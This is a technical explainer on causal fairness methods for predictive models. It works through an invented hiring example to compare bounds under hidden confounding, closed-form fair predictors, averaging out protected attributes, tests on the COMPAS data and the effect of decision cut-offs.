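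Selection could produce the whole certificate gap in the hiring example. Suppose 40% of men and 40% of women in the town hold a certificate, but men who hold one are six times as likely to apply as men who don't. Then 80% of male applicants would hold one. As when men and women are recruited from different places, the total effect of sex on the score would be 0.22, not 0.38. If S means the entry on the form, selection happens before the attribute takes effect and causes no such error.

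### Allowing for hidden causes

A developer who suspects a hidden common cause can ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) use a number, Γ, to limit how strongly hidden causes can be related to the attribute. Γ=1 allows no relation, and larger values allow stronger ones. For each value, they calculate the largest and smallest direct and indirect effects that the data allow, then fit a predictor whose worst-case effects stay within a chosen bound. Because the predictor is a known function, they need limits only for the mediator's distribution during fitting.

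In one test on synthetic data, the direct effect was between 0.06 and 0.14 for an ordinary predictor, between 0.05 and 0.06 for one fitted as though there were no hidden causes, and between 0.00 and 0.01 for one fitted with the paper's method. The improvement over the second predictor is less certain than these ranges suggest, because that predictor's results varied by about 0.05 across only five runs. The method does not cover hidden common causes of the mediator and the outcome, such as diligence. This gap would be serious in a study of supervisors' ratings, but it matters much less for a constraint on the score. The developer still has to choose Γ, which the data can't determine.

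Another approach is to make no assumption about the strength of hidden causes and report every effect consistent with the data. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) finds this range by searching over all causal models that match both the diagram and the data. The predictor is fair if the whole range lies within the tolerated limits and unfair if the whole range lies outside them. Otherwise, the data are not enough to tell. In a synthetic example without hidden common causes, the range was 0.177 to 0.184, above the paper's limit of 0.1. With a hidden common cause, the ranges for four groups of people were each 1.0 wide. One ran from −0.45 to 0.55, too wide to show whether the effect, which was really 0.15, was positive or negative.

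*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* reports similar trouble with real COMPAS scores. The 95% interval for the indirect effect of sex ran from about −6 to 17 percentage points. For race, the paper gives a direct effect of exactly zero, only because its diagram has no arrow from race to the score. An algorithm inferred that diagram from the data and some background knowledge. The method attributes the racial gap of about 25 points to hidden common causes. Nabi and Shpitser used records from the same county with a diagram that included the arrow, and they concluded that COMPAS was severely discriminatory. The bounds account for hidden causes that the diagram allows for, but they can be wrong if the diagram is missing an arrow.

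### Whether to alter the diagram

Researchers disagree about what to do when the chosen effect can't be estimated. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* proposes removing arrows into the decision until the effect can be estimated. Suppose a lender's decisions depend on race, income and postcode, and income also influences where people live. People accept the path from race through income to the loan but reject any path through postcode. Income is then a recanting witness, because it lies on both an accepted path and a rejected one, and the method removes the arrow from postcode to the loan. The paper defends this on the grounds that a lender may want to prevent discrimination even if nobody can measure it precisely.

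Nabi and Shpitser object that if the original diagram was right, conclusions from the altered one are not about the real world. They would rather admit failure and wait for a better method than make an improper correction. They suggest three alternatives:

- measure the hidden common causes, or find reliable proxies for them;
- constrain a larger effect that can be estimated and includes the unfair paths, provided that the effects along all its paths have the same sign;
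- use bounds on the original effect.

The objection is strongest for claims about past loans, because deleting an arrow from a diagram doesn't change how loan officers behaved. A developer can remove postcode from a predictor, but income would then partly act as a proxy for postcode, just as the certificate does for sex when the employer drops sex. Some of the unfair influence would return through a path that the altered diagram counts as fair.

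The three researchers who proposed deleting arrows later co-wrote *PC-Fairness*, which uses one of these alternatives, bounds. It cites their earlier paper among those whose simplifying assumptions may badly damage a predictor's performance.

### Choosing an effect because it is easier to estimate

When two effects express the same moral judgement, weaker assumptions are a good reason to choose one over the other. For example, if people want equally qualified applicants to get equal scores, the developer can remove every controlled direct effect, which requires no assumption about hidden causes and also removes the natural direct effect. A stricter substitute is also acceptable if meeting it guarantees that the original requirement is met, though the developer should report how much accuracy the predictor loses.

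Choosing an effect because it is easier to estimate is much harder to defend when that effect leaves out an influence people object to. The construction firm could easily estimate the controlled direct effect of sex, but removing it would leave the unfair influence through children in place. In a study of real outcomes, the easier effect can instead include an influence people accept. An auditor might report the total effect of sex on ratings because it needs the fewest assumptions, and so count the path through the certificate as discrimination even though the community accepts it.

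In both cases, the developer or auditor should report that the data can't answer the original question, give any available bounds, and ask the people who judged the paths whether they would accept the substitute. Those people may prefer a rough answer about the influence they object to over a precise answer about a different one.

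## Fitting the predictor

Once the developer has chosen an effect that can be estimated from the data, an exact formula gives the predictor with the lowest squared error among those without that effect. The developer can first fit an unconstrained predictor with any ordinary machine-learning method, then use the formula to correct it.

### Deriving the correction

Write ψ₀ for the unconstrained predictor. Because ψ₀ is the average outcome among people with the same inputs, the error of any other predictor ψ splits into two parts:

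E[(Y − ψ)²] = E[(Y − ψ₀)²] + E[(ψ − ψ₀)²].

The first part is the same for every ψ, so the developer needs the predictor closest to ψ₀ that satisfies the constraint. The second part is then the error that the constraint adds.

The total, direct and path-specific effects on a predictor are all weighted averages of its predictions, so each has the form

Θ(ψ) = E[D(Z) × ψ(Z)].

The weight D(Z) is the *gradient* of the effect. It is large for people who are rare in the pool but whose predictions strongly influence the effect.

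Nabi and colleagues solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that sets a price on the effect. They minimise the error plus λ times the effect. At the minimum, a small change to the prediction for any one kind of person must make no difference to that sum, which requires

2(ψ(z) − ψ₀(z)) + λD(z) = 0 for every z.

Rearranging gives ψ(z) = ψ₀(z) − (λ/2)D(z). This predictor's effect is Θ(ψ₀) − (λ/2)E[D²], which is zero when λ/2 = Θ(ψ₀)/E[D²]. The fair predictor is therefore

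ψ*(z) = ψ₀(z) − Θ(ψ₀) × D(z) / E[D²].

The fair prediction is the unconstrained prediction minus a correction, which is the effect Θ(ψ₀) times the gradient D, divided by the mean squared gradient E[D²]. The mean squared change in the predictions is therefore Θ(ψ₀)²/E[D²], which is also the added error.

If the community tolerates an effect of up to t, the developer replaces Θ(ψ₀) in the formula with Θ(ψ₀) − t. No correction is needed if the unconstrained effect is already within this bound. The added error grows with the square of the effect removed, so leaving a small fraction of the effect in place reduces the added error by a larger fraction. In the hiring example, tolerating a total effect of 0.05 leaves 13% of the original effect and reduces the added error by 25%.

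The corrections average to zero over the pool. Nabi and Benkeser explain that adding the same amount to everyone's prediction doesn't change the effect, so if the corrections had a non-zero average, the developer could subtract that average from every prediction and get a more accurate predictor that was just as fair.

### The gradient for each effect

For the total effect, the gradient is

D = (2S − 1) / P(S | X).

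The numerator is 1 for people with S=1 and −1 for people with S=0. The denominator is the probability of a person's actual value of S given their background variables.

For the natural direct effect, the gradient has an extra factor:

D = (2S − 1) / P(S | X) × P(M | S=0, X) / P(M | S, X).

The factor is 1 for the reference group. For everyone else, it is the frequency of their mediator value in the reference group divided by its frequency in their own group.

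The invented hiring example has no background variables and half the applicants are men, so the gradient of the total effect is −2 for women and 2 for men. For the natural direct effect with women as the reference group, the gradient is still −2 for women, but it is 2 × 0.6/0.2 = 6 for men without a certificate and 2 × 0.4/0.8 = 1 for men with one.

The 6 is the ratio of two shares, 0.6 and 0.1. Men without a certificate make up 10% of the pool, but their score has a weight of 0.6 in the natural direct effect because 60% of women have no certificate. Lowering the score of this small group therefore reduces the average effect with little loss of overall accuracy, but it disadvantages the men in the group.

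| Applicant | Share of pool | Unconstrained score | Gradient, total effect | Score with no total effect | Gradient, natural direct effect | Score with no natural direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, no certificate | 30% | 0.20 | −2 | 0.39 | −2 | 0.26 |
| Woman, certificate | 20% | 0.50 | −2 | 0.69 | −2 | 0.56 |
| Man, no certificate | 10% | 0.30 | 2 | 0.11 | 6 | 0.12 |
| Man, certificate | 40% | 0.80 | 2 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.77 |

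The mean squared gradient of the total effect is 4. The total effect is 0.38, so the correction is 0.38 × 2/4 = 0.19 in each direction, and the mean squared change is 0.38²/4 = 0.0361.

The mean squared gradient of the natural direct effect is 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 36 + 0.4 × 1 = 6. The effect is 0.18, so the formula multiplies each gradient by 0.18/6 = 0.03. Predictions rise by 0.06 for women, and fall by 0.18 for men without a certificate and by 0.03 for men with one. The mean squared change is only 0.18²/6 = 0.0054.

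The drawback of that small change is that this predictor still has controlled direct effects of −0.14 without a certificate and +0.21 with one. The correction turned a 0.1 advantage for men without a certificate into a disadvantage, and reduced the 0.3 advantage for men with one by less than a third.

With men as the reference group, the same formula gives 0.23 for women without a certificate and 0.20 for men without one, and 0.70 for both women and men with one. The controlled effects are −0.03 without a certificate and about +0.01 with one, so this version treats equally qualified men and women almost alike. Its mean squared change is 0.0127, more than twice that of the earlier version. The near-equality is a coincidence of these figures, so a developer who wants it should require it directly.

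If the direct path is unfair, a path-specific effect needs one such factor for each mediator that stays at its reference value. The invented construction firm treats only the path from sex through the strength test as fair, so the test contributes a factor and the number of children does not. The formula then raises every woman's score by 0.10 and lowers men's scores by 0.04 to 0.20, with a mean squared change of 0.012.

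### Yes-or-no outcomes

Squared error also works when the outcome is yes or no, as in the hiring example, but the correction can produce impossible probabilities. If a man's unconstrained score were 0.15, removing the total effect would give him −0.04.

Developers often fit probabilities with a different measure of error, called log loss or cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. It is the average of −Y log ψ − (1 − Y) log(1 − ψ). Without a constraint, the best predictor is still ψ₀. With one, the condition for each kind of person becomes

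ψ(z) = ψ₀(z) − λD(z) × ψ(z)(1 − ψ(z)).

The new factor ψ(1 − ψ) is largest at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at either end, so predictions close to 0 or 1 move less and can't leave the permitted range. Since ψ appears on both sides, the developer has to solve a quadratic equation for each person:

λDψ² − (1 + λD)ψ + ψ₀ = 0.

Exactly one solution lies between 0 and 1:

ψ = [1 + λD − √((1 + λD)² − 4λDψ₀)] / (2λD).

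(The version that Nabi and Benkeser print has the wrong sign before the square root for people with S=0. The one in Nabi and colleagues is correct.)

No formula gives λ itself. Nabi and colleagues try a grid of values, compute the predictions for each, and keep the value that brings the effect closest to zero. In the hiring example, listing women without and with a certificate and then men without and with one, the results are:

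| Constraint | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| No total effect | 0.39, 0.69, 0.11, 0.61 | 0.40, 0.68, 0.18, 0.60 |
| No natural direct effect | 0.26, 0.56, 0.12, 0.77 | 0.27, 0.59, 0.15, 0.77 |

The scores differ most for men without a certificate. When the total effect is constrained to zero, they score 0.18 instead of 0.11, because log loss heavily penalizes a prediction so far below the true rate of 30%. A third option is to define the effect as a log odds ratio instead of a difference in probabilities. Nabi and Benkeser show that the solution under log loss then has the same simple form as under squared error.

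### Working from data

In practice, the developer has to estimate everything in the formula. The procedure for squared error is:

1. Fit a model of the outcome using all the inputs, including the attribute.
2. Fit a model of the attribute given the background variables and, for a natural direct effect, a model of the mediators.
3. Estimate the effect on the fitted predictor's output, preferably with the plug-in method described in the previous section.
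4. Compute each person's gradient and the mean squared gradient.
5. Subtract the correction.

Step 2 is hard if there are many mediators, because the developer would have to model how all of them vary together. But the gradient depends only on a ratio, which the developer can compute using Bayes' rule and two ordinary classifiers that predict the attribute, one with the mediators as inputs and one without. In the hiring example, 75% of applicants without a certificate are women and 25% are men. Because the pool is evenly split, the ratio for a man without a certificate is 0.75/0.25 = 3, the same as 0.6/0.2.

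Nabi and colleagues tested the procedure on 1,000 simulated datasets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,600 people. With correct models, the error approached the lowest possible value as the samples grew, and the effect was usually close to zero. They also added up to 100 background variables and fitted the models with the lasso, a method that discards weak predictors. The error then fell more slowly, but the total effect stayed close to zero at every sample size.

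The corrections may stop cancelling the total effect if the pool's background variables change, for example because applicants become older. The developer can recompute the effect as soon as each new pool arrives, because it depends on the applicants' inputs and not on their eventual ratings.

### Dropping the attribute or averaging it out

None of these formulas makes every controlled effect zero. An employer who wants equally qualified men and women to get the same score has to leave sex out of the scoring and decide how much the certificate should count.

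The obvious method is to fit the model without sex. This gives a score of 0.225 to people who have no certificate and 0.70 to people who have one. These are the true rates of good ratings in those two groups, so no other score based on the certificate alone is more accurate. The mean squared change is 0.01275.

Alternatively, the employer can fit the model with sex and then average it out, which produces the "sex in fitting only" scores shown earlier. For each file, the employer averages the scores it would get as a woman's and as a man's, weighted by the shares of women and men in the pool. This gives 0.25 without a certificate and 0.65 with one. The mean squared change is slightly larger, at 0.0145.

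Dropping sex and averaging it out both take a weighted average of the woman's and the man's score for the same certificate status, but the weights differ. Dropping sex weights the scores by the proportions of women and men with that status, and most certificate holders are men. A certificate adds 0.475 to the score when the employer drops sex and 0.40 when the employer averages it out. The extra 0.075 arises because the certificate acts as a proxy for sex.

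An employer could also score everyone as though they had the same sex. The table compares all four options:

| Method | No certificate | Certificate | Mean squared change | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score everyone as a woman | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.0370 | 0.12 |
| Score everyone as a man | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.0210 | 0.20 |
| Drop sex | 0.225 | 0.70 | 0.01275 | 0.19 |
| Average sex out | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.0145 | 0.16 |

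Averaging out the protected attribute shifts the mean score to 0.49, while 51% of applicants earn a good rating. Adding 0.02 to every score corrects the mean without creating a direct effect and reduces the mean squared change to 0.0141.

Economists and actuaries arrived at the same method in other ways. Pope and Sydnor proposed it in 2011 for statistical profiling, such as predicting which unemployed people will need help finding work. They included the characteristics that society considers unacceptable to use for prediction when estimating the model, so that the remaining variables would not absorb their influence. They then made predictions with those characteristics set to their average values for everyone. In insurance, a "discrimination-free" price is the average of the model's prices for each value of the protected attribute, with weights that don't depend on the customer's other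 details. An insurer also has to correct the overall price level, or its premiums may not cover its claims.

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, give the method a causal justification. They call it a marginal interventional mixture and call the proxy effect of dropping an attribute "induced" discrimination. In their example, biased clerks set loan interest rates using salary and race but ignore postcode, which is correlated with race. A model fitted to those rates without race uses postcode to set rates, and relies on it more when the correlation is stronger. If the model includes race during fitting and then averages it out, postcode has no influence, just as it had none on the clerks.

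The method removes only the direct effect. If salary itself reflects discrimination, Grabowicz and colleagues suggest correcting it first. The developer models salary, averages race out of that model, and puts the corrected salary into the loan model. In a linear example, they show that this approach has a lower squared error than an earlier method that sets everyone's race to one reference value. But in that example the two methods' predictions differ only by a constant, so they rank people identically, and adjusting the average prediction would remove the difference.

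Unlike dropping the protected attribute, averaging it out requires predictions for combinations of attributes that may not exist. Grabowicz and colleagues also ran their method on the Adult census data, where the model has to predict the incomes of women listed as husbands. Their method preserved the influence of being a husband, which they count as a success, but a score that favors husbands still favors men.

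If people accept the certificate because it measures skill, averaging out the protected attribute is the better choice, since it weights the certificate only by how well it predicts the outcome within each sex. This raises mean squared error by 0.0014 after the adjustment for level. Dropping the attribute is reasonable if the developer has no data on it, or if the other inputs are so closely tied to it that the fitted model could not reliably separate their effects.

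### The earlier route through constrained likelihood

The closed-form solution replaced a more laborious method, in which Nabi and Shpitser chose the model parameters that made the observed data most probable while keeping the estimated effect within a bound. This is simple in a linear model with no interactions, because the direct effect is the attribute's coefficient, and setting it to zero is the same as dropping the attribute. In most other models, the best parameters are difficult to find, and the software may return a poor solution.

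Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, made the search easier by rewriting the outcome model so that the unfair effect is a single coefficient. They also made the weight given to each person's background variables adjustable. On synthetic data with a direct effect of 2.19, mean squared error was 1.00 without a constraint, 3.50 with the original method, 3.38 with the rewritten model and 1.17 with adjustable weights.

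The version that achieves 1.17 has a direct effect close to zero in the reweighted population. The effect may be larger among the real applicants the predictor will score, because their backgrounds keep their original weights. The closed-form solution sets the effect to zero in the actual applicant pool.

### Tests on the COMPAS data

Researchers have tried several of these methods on the COMPAS records from Broward County. In the test by Nabi and Shpitser described earlier, holding the direct effect of race close to zero reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race from the inputs reduced it to 64.0%.

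They conclude that dropping race is the worse choice because race is informative. But race multiplied the odds of reoffending by only 1.3 once the model included age, gender and prior convictions, so it is hard to see why dropping it would lower accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. They report one accuracy figure per method, with no margin of error.

The results on the Adult data give more reason to doubt these comparisons. Dropping gender reduced accuracy to 42%, far worse than predicting a low income for everyone. A properly refitted model would not do that badly just because it lacked one column, so the comparisons are weak evidence against dropping an attribute.

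Nabi and Shpitser reported an odds ratio of 2.1 for race's direct effect on the COMPAS score itself. They did not calculate it by switching race in the score's formula, which does not include race, so the switch would not have changed the score.

The first model predicted the score from prior convictions, age and gender. A second model, which also included race, was used to estimate the direct effect. For each combination of convictions, age and gender, the second model's predictions had to average to the first model's prediction, but they could still differ by race.

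In the hiring example, a model without sex gives a score of 0.225 to people without a certificate and 0.70 to people with one, and its direct effect is zero. The original table has the same averages for these two groups, even though men in it score higher than women with the same certificate status. A wider model that includes sex and has to match those averages can therefore have a direct effect of 0.18.

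The figure of 2.1 describes how differently COMPAS rated Black and white defendants with similar public records. Those records lack some COMPAS inputs, such as family history and social status, so the figure can't show whether COMPAS would score a Black and a white defendant with identical COMPAS files differently.

Nabi and colleagues later applied the closed-form approach to the same records, using log loss. COMPAS is the only real dataset in the main text of their paper, including its 2025 revision. Over 100 random splits into training and test data, the direct effect of race on predicted reoffending averaged 0.044. If everyone had the prior convictions expected of a white defendant of the same age and gender, being Black instead of white would raise the predicted probability by 4.4 percentage points. This roughly matches the earlier odds ratio of 1.3, which would raise a probability of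 40% to about 46%.

They removed the direct effect with the closed-form predictor and compared it with a constrained likelihood method that allowed an effect of up to 0.001. The closed-form predictor was better at ranking people who reoffended above people who did not, whether they fitted its component models with simple regressions or with ensembles of decision trees. Its estimated direct effect on the test data was exactly zero, against 0.0013 for the constrained method. The zero confirms that the correction works as derived, but not that the models of race and prior convictions are right, because the estimate of the remaining effect relies on such models too.

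Grabowicz and colleagues tested averaging out on a version of the data from which they had deleted 500 records of Black defendants who had not reoffended, which made race look more predictive than it was. Across 30 random splits, averaging out removed the influence of race and kept the influence of age and prior convictions close to that in the full model. Most of the standard fairness methods they compared it with produced smaller gaps between the groups' average predictions but were significantly less accurate. Those methods also either still used race or changed how much age or prior convictions counted.

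Whether averaging out is the best method depends on how a community judges prior convictions. A community that accepts the influence of prior convictions would want to preserve it, as averaging out does. One that thinks the convictions reflect uneven policing would prefer the smaller gaps, and should constrain the total effect or a path-specific effect instead.

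## Checking who is affected and what the constraint costs

A predictor can meet a constraint on an average effect by changing a few people's predictions a lot. Neither the average effect nor the overall accuracy shows who those people are, so the developer has to look at individual predictions before anyone uses them.

### Where the correction falls

Nabi and Benkeser's example in which the attribute's effect reversed at the ends of the range also shows whose predictions the correction changes. A background variable X is spread evenly from −2 to 2. The probability of S=1 is 1/(1 + e^(−X)), which rises from 12% at X=−2 to 88% at X=2. The unconstrained prediction is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.75S, so the total effect is 0.75.

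Scoring everyone as S=0 removes this effect. It lowers half of all predictions by 0.75, which gives a mean squared change of 0.28. The closed-form solution also removes the effect, but its mean squared change is only about 0.10. It achieves this by making the largest changes for people whose value of S is rare at their value of X:

| Person | Unconstrained prediction | Prediction with no total effect |
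|---|---|---|
| S=0, X=−2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| S=1, X=−2 | 0.85 | −0.27 |
| S=0, X=0 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| S=1, X=0 | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| S=0, X=2 | 0.90 | 2.02 |
| S=1, X=2 | 1.65 | 1.50 |

The prediction for a person with S=0 and X=2 rises from 0.90 to 2.02, higher than anyone's unconstrained prediction. People with S=0 and X above 1, together with people with S=1 and X below −1, make up about 9% of the population but account for half of the total squared change. The invented hiring score has a similar problem, because when its natural direct effect is zero, men without a certificate make up 10% of the pool but account for 60% of the squared change.

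Positivity means that people with each value of the attribute occur at every level of the background variables. Where one value is very rare, changing a few predictions by a large amount shifts the average effect a lot but reduces overall accuracy only slightly. Nabi and Benkeser call this a "blessing of positivity violations". If X ran from −4 to 4 in their example, the mean squared change would fall from 0.10 to 0.036, while the largest individual change would rise from 1.1 to 2.7. A developer who looked only at accuracy would think the version with X from −4 to 4 was better. The extreme predictions are also the least reliable, because they depend on estimates of very small probabilities.

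Nabi and Benkeser suggest checking which groups the correction affects and considering a constraint within subgroups instead. The choice of subgroups matters. Splitting their population at X=0, for example, would leave the formula's predictions unchanged, because each half contains the same mixture of common and rare combinations.

Requiring a zero effect at every value of X works much better. The most accurate prediction is then 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.75 × P(S=1 | X), whichever value of S a person has. The mean squared change rises only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.107, and the largest individual change falls from 1.12 to 0.66. With no mediators among the inputs, imposing this constraint is the same as dropping the attribute.

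With dozens of background variables, a developer can't constrain every combination separately, and estimates for small subgroups are noisy. A practical approach is to start with the subgroups where one value of the attribute is rare, since the average constraint is likely to change predictions for those people most.

### When a score becomes a decision

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that research on causal fairness sometimes blurs the difference between a prediction and a decision. Even when a predictor's scores meet a fairness constraint, the decisions made by applying a cut-off to those scores may violate it.

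The hiring score with no natural direct effect gives women 0.26 without a certificate and 0.56 with one, and gives men 0.12 and 0.77. If the employer shortlists everyone who scores above 0.6, it shortlists only men with a certificate. Among applicants with the women's certificate rate of 40%, it would shortlist 40% if it scored them all as men and nobody if it scored them all as women. The natural direct effect on selection is therefore 0.4, the same as before the constraint.

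Other cut-offs give very different results:

| Cut-off | Direct effect on selection, unconstrained score | Direct effect on selection, constrained score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 0.60 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

At a cut-off of 0.25, the constraint turns a large advantage for men into an equally large advantage for women. A score with no total effect can also favour one group. With a cut-off of 0.6, it shortlists 80% of the men and 40% of the women.

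If equally qualified men and women get the same score, they also get the same decision at any cut-off. This is another reason to remove the direct effect at every mediator value, not just on average.

An employer that also objects to the effect through the certificate can constrain the decision itself. The developer chooses a selection probability for each kind of file, subject to the number of places and the required effect. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that when the relevant causal quantities are known, choosing these probabilities is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The employer could also shortlist each applicant with a probability equal to the score, so that selection would have the same average effect as the score, but few employers would want to hire that way. Separate cut-offs for men and women could remove the effect too, but they are open to the same legal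 objection as adding points to women's scores.

### Whether a better policy is always available

Nilforoshan and colleagues also raise a more general objection, proving that when a decision policy satisfies a common causal definition of fairness, the organisation could almost always have adopted another policy that is better for everyone in a broad class of stakeholders.

In the paper's example, a college with a limited number of places wants its students to graduate and also wants more students from an underrepresented racial group, called the target group. The stakeholders may disagree about how much diversity matters, but they must agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how applicants rank within each racial group.

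Under these conditions, an efficient policy admits the applicants in each group who rank above that group's cut-off. With two groups, the college can use one cut-off to fill its places and the other to satisfy one fairness condition. If a definition of fairness imposes more than one condition, an efficient policy can meet them all only by coincidence. The theorem makes "coincidence" precise with a mathematical notion of "almost every" population. It also assumes that the benefit of admitting people varies smoothly, with no large group tied at the same value.

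Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 simulated applicants, a third of them in the target group. Members of that group have fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowers their preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and the test score, and admits half the applicants. For every causal definition tested, some other policy produced more graduates and admitted more people from the target group.

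The result was worst for counterfactual fairness and for a path-specific constraint that blocked race's influence on the test score through education. The only policy that satisfied either constraint was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50% chance.

The constraint requires that the best chance of admission any applicant has must equal the average chance over all the files that applicant might have had as a member of the other group. No file has a better chance, so every file in that average must have the same one. In the simulation, any test score is possible after a change of race, so every applicant must have the same chance. Counterfactual fairness gave every applicant in the hiring example the same score for the same reason. The argument fails if race shifts every test score by the same number of points, because group cut-offs that differ by that number would then comply. Nilforoshan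 and colleagues consider such a uniform shift unlikely in practice.

The theorem covers counterfactual fairness and path-specific constraints that apply within two or more subgroups. It therefore covers some versions of the remedy for uneven burdens described above, if the developer imposes them on decisions.

Nabi and Benkeser constrain total, natural direct and path-specific effects as single averages over the whole pool, and such constraints seem to fall outside the theorem's stated conditions. Nilforoshan and colleagues write that looser variants such as Nabi and Shpitser's are typically still inefficient, but there is an exception in their own simulation. Nothing in the simulation causes race, so the average total effect of race on admission is just the difference between the groups' admission rates. The college could remove it by admitting the half of each group most likely to graduate.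 No other policy that admits as many people from the target group would produce more graduates, so this policy is efficient.

The theorem also does not always apply to a ban on direct effects at every test score. It assumes that the benefit of admitting someone as a member of one group does not determine the benefit of admitting the same person as a member of the other. This assumption fails if the test score is the only input besides race, because the score then determines both benefits. In that case, a single test cut-off for everyone has no direct effect, and the theorem does not show that it is inefficient. With several test scores, the best weights might differ by race, and ignoring race could reduce the number of graduates.

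The stakeholders in the theorem care about who is admitted but not why. They don't include people who think it is wrong for race to influence admission along a certain path, whatever the results. Those people could accept that a constraint leads to fewer graduates and still want it, just as someone might support a fair trial even though it costs more than an unfair one.

The better policy may also be illegal. The lottery admits half of the target group, so a policy that beats it on diversity has to admit more than half. Because this group has lower test scores on average, the college would need to set a lower admission threshold for it, and the US Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions in 2023.

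Nilforoshan and colleagues would prefer to include diversity in the goal and then look for the policy with the best expected results. They acknowledge that this requires estimates of the decisions' effects and agreement about what people want. Their result is a strong argument against using counterfactual fairness to allocate scarce places, but a much weaker one against removing a direct effect.

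### Pricing each path

Before choosing a constraint, the developer can calculate how much accuracy each path contributes. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, do this by fitting a separate predictor for every combination of direct, indirect and "spurious" effects that a developer might remove. The spurious effect comes from background variables correlated with the attribute.

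Their predictors must also keep each accepted effect the same size as it is in the real outcome, as *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* recommends. The hiring score with no natural direct effect does not do this, because removing the direct effect made the certificate matter more for men. When applicants are scored as men, the difference in certificate rates accounts for 0.20 of the gap in real ratings but 0.26 of the gap in scores.

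These are the costs for the hiring score, with women as the reference group:

| Effect removed | Added squared error | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, with the certificate effect kept at 0.20 | 0.0081 | 0.20 |
| Certificate effect, with the direct effect kept at 0.18 | 0.0300 | 0.18 |
| Both effects separately | 0.0561 | 0 |
| Total effect, allowing the two to offset each other | 0.0361 | 0 |

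Removing the direct and indirect effects of sex separately reduces accuracy more than removing only the total effect. If only the total effect must be zero, the developer can keep some of the certificate's predictive value and cancel its influence on the average gap with an opposing direct effect. An employer that says it wants "no effect of sex by any route" should decide whether it means that the total effect is zero or that each effect is zero.

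How much error removing an effect adds depends on what the developer has already removed. Removing the direct effect adds 0.0081 if it comes first and 0.0561 − 0.0300 = 0.0261 if it comes second. Plečko and Bareinboim average over every possible order, a method from game theory called the Shapley value. This gives 0.0171 for the direct effect and 0.0390 for the certificate effect. They then divide the reduction in the gap by the added error. This ratio is about twice as large for the direct effect as for the certificate effect.

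The averages are useful for comparing paths, but no available predictor loses exactly that much performance. For an employer that plans to remove only the direct effect, the relevant figure is 0.0081.

Plečko and Bareinboim tried the method with small neural networks on three real datasets. For the COMPAS records and the credit data, they measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it.

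- **COMPAS records, by race:** removing the indirect effect cost about 12% of AUROC and removing the spurious effect cost 6%. The cost of removing the direct effect was negligible.
- **Credit-card defaults, by gender:** removing the indirect effect cost 5% of AUROC. The costs for the other two effects were not significantly different from zero.
- **Salaries in 2018 US census data, by gender:** the indirect effect was again the most expensive to remove, but removing the direct effect gave the largest reduction in the gap for each unit of accuracy lost.

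They conclude that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict when fairness means removing causal effects. Their COMPAS results suggest that the conflict is small for someone who accepts the influence of prior offences and objects only to the direct effect of race. This is another reason to doubt Nabi and Shpitser's figure for how much accuracy is lost by dropping race.

Removing the indirect effect greatly reduces accuracy in all three datasets, which is unsurprising because the mediators include offence counts, financial history and education. An employer or lender could cite this loss as evidence that it needs a mediator, but not as evidence that the path through the mediator is fair. The measured loss also depends on the recorded outcome. If supervisors underrate women, a score that doesn't reproduce their prejudice will look less accurate when compared with their ratings, even if it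 predicts the quality of people's work better.

### A checklist before use

The developer should run these checks on data that played no part in fitting the predictor, and report the uncertainty in any effect that had to be estimated:

1. **Effects at each mediator value.** Score each file with both values of the attribute. If there are too many combinations to list, look at the largest differences, and include invented files for combinations that nobody in one group has yet.
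2. **Both reference groups.** Calculate the natural direct effect with each group's mediators.
3. **Largest individual changes.** Compare each prediction with the unconstrained one. Find out what the people with the biggest changes have in common and how many of them there are.
4. **Effects after the cut-off.** Recalculate the chosen effect on the actual decisions, then try slightly higher and lower cut-offs.
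5. **Accepted paths and cost.** Check whether the correction has strengthened or weakened an influence that people accept, and report the added error.
6. **Changes in the population.** Repeat the checks when the mix of applicants, the mediator rates or the cut-off changes. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that even a minor shift can break conditions that a set of cut-offs met by chance.

The table shows the results of several of these checks for three versions of the hiring score. Positive effects favour men.

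| Check | No natural direct effect | No total effect | Sex in fitting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect without a certificate | −0.14 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Direct effect with a certificate | +0.21 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Natural direct effect, women as reference | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Natural direct effect, men as reference | +0.14 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Largest individual change | 0.18 (men without a certificate) | 0.19 (everyone) | 0.15 (certificate holders) |
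| Natural direct effect on selection at 0.6, women as reference | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect on selection at 0.6 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Natural direct effect if 80% of women held a certificate, women as reference | +0.14 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Total effect if 80% of women held a certificate | +0.14 | −0.12 | 0 |

At a cut-off of 0.6, the score that uses sex only during fitting still shortlists 80% of the men and 40% of the women, because it shortlists all certificate holders and nobody else.
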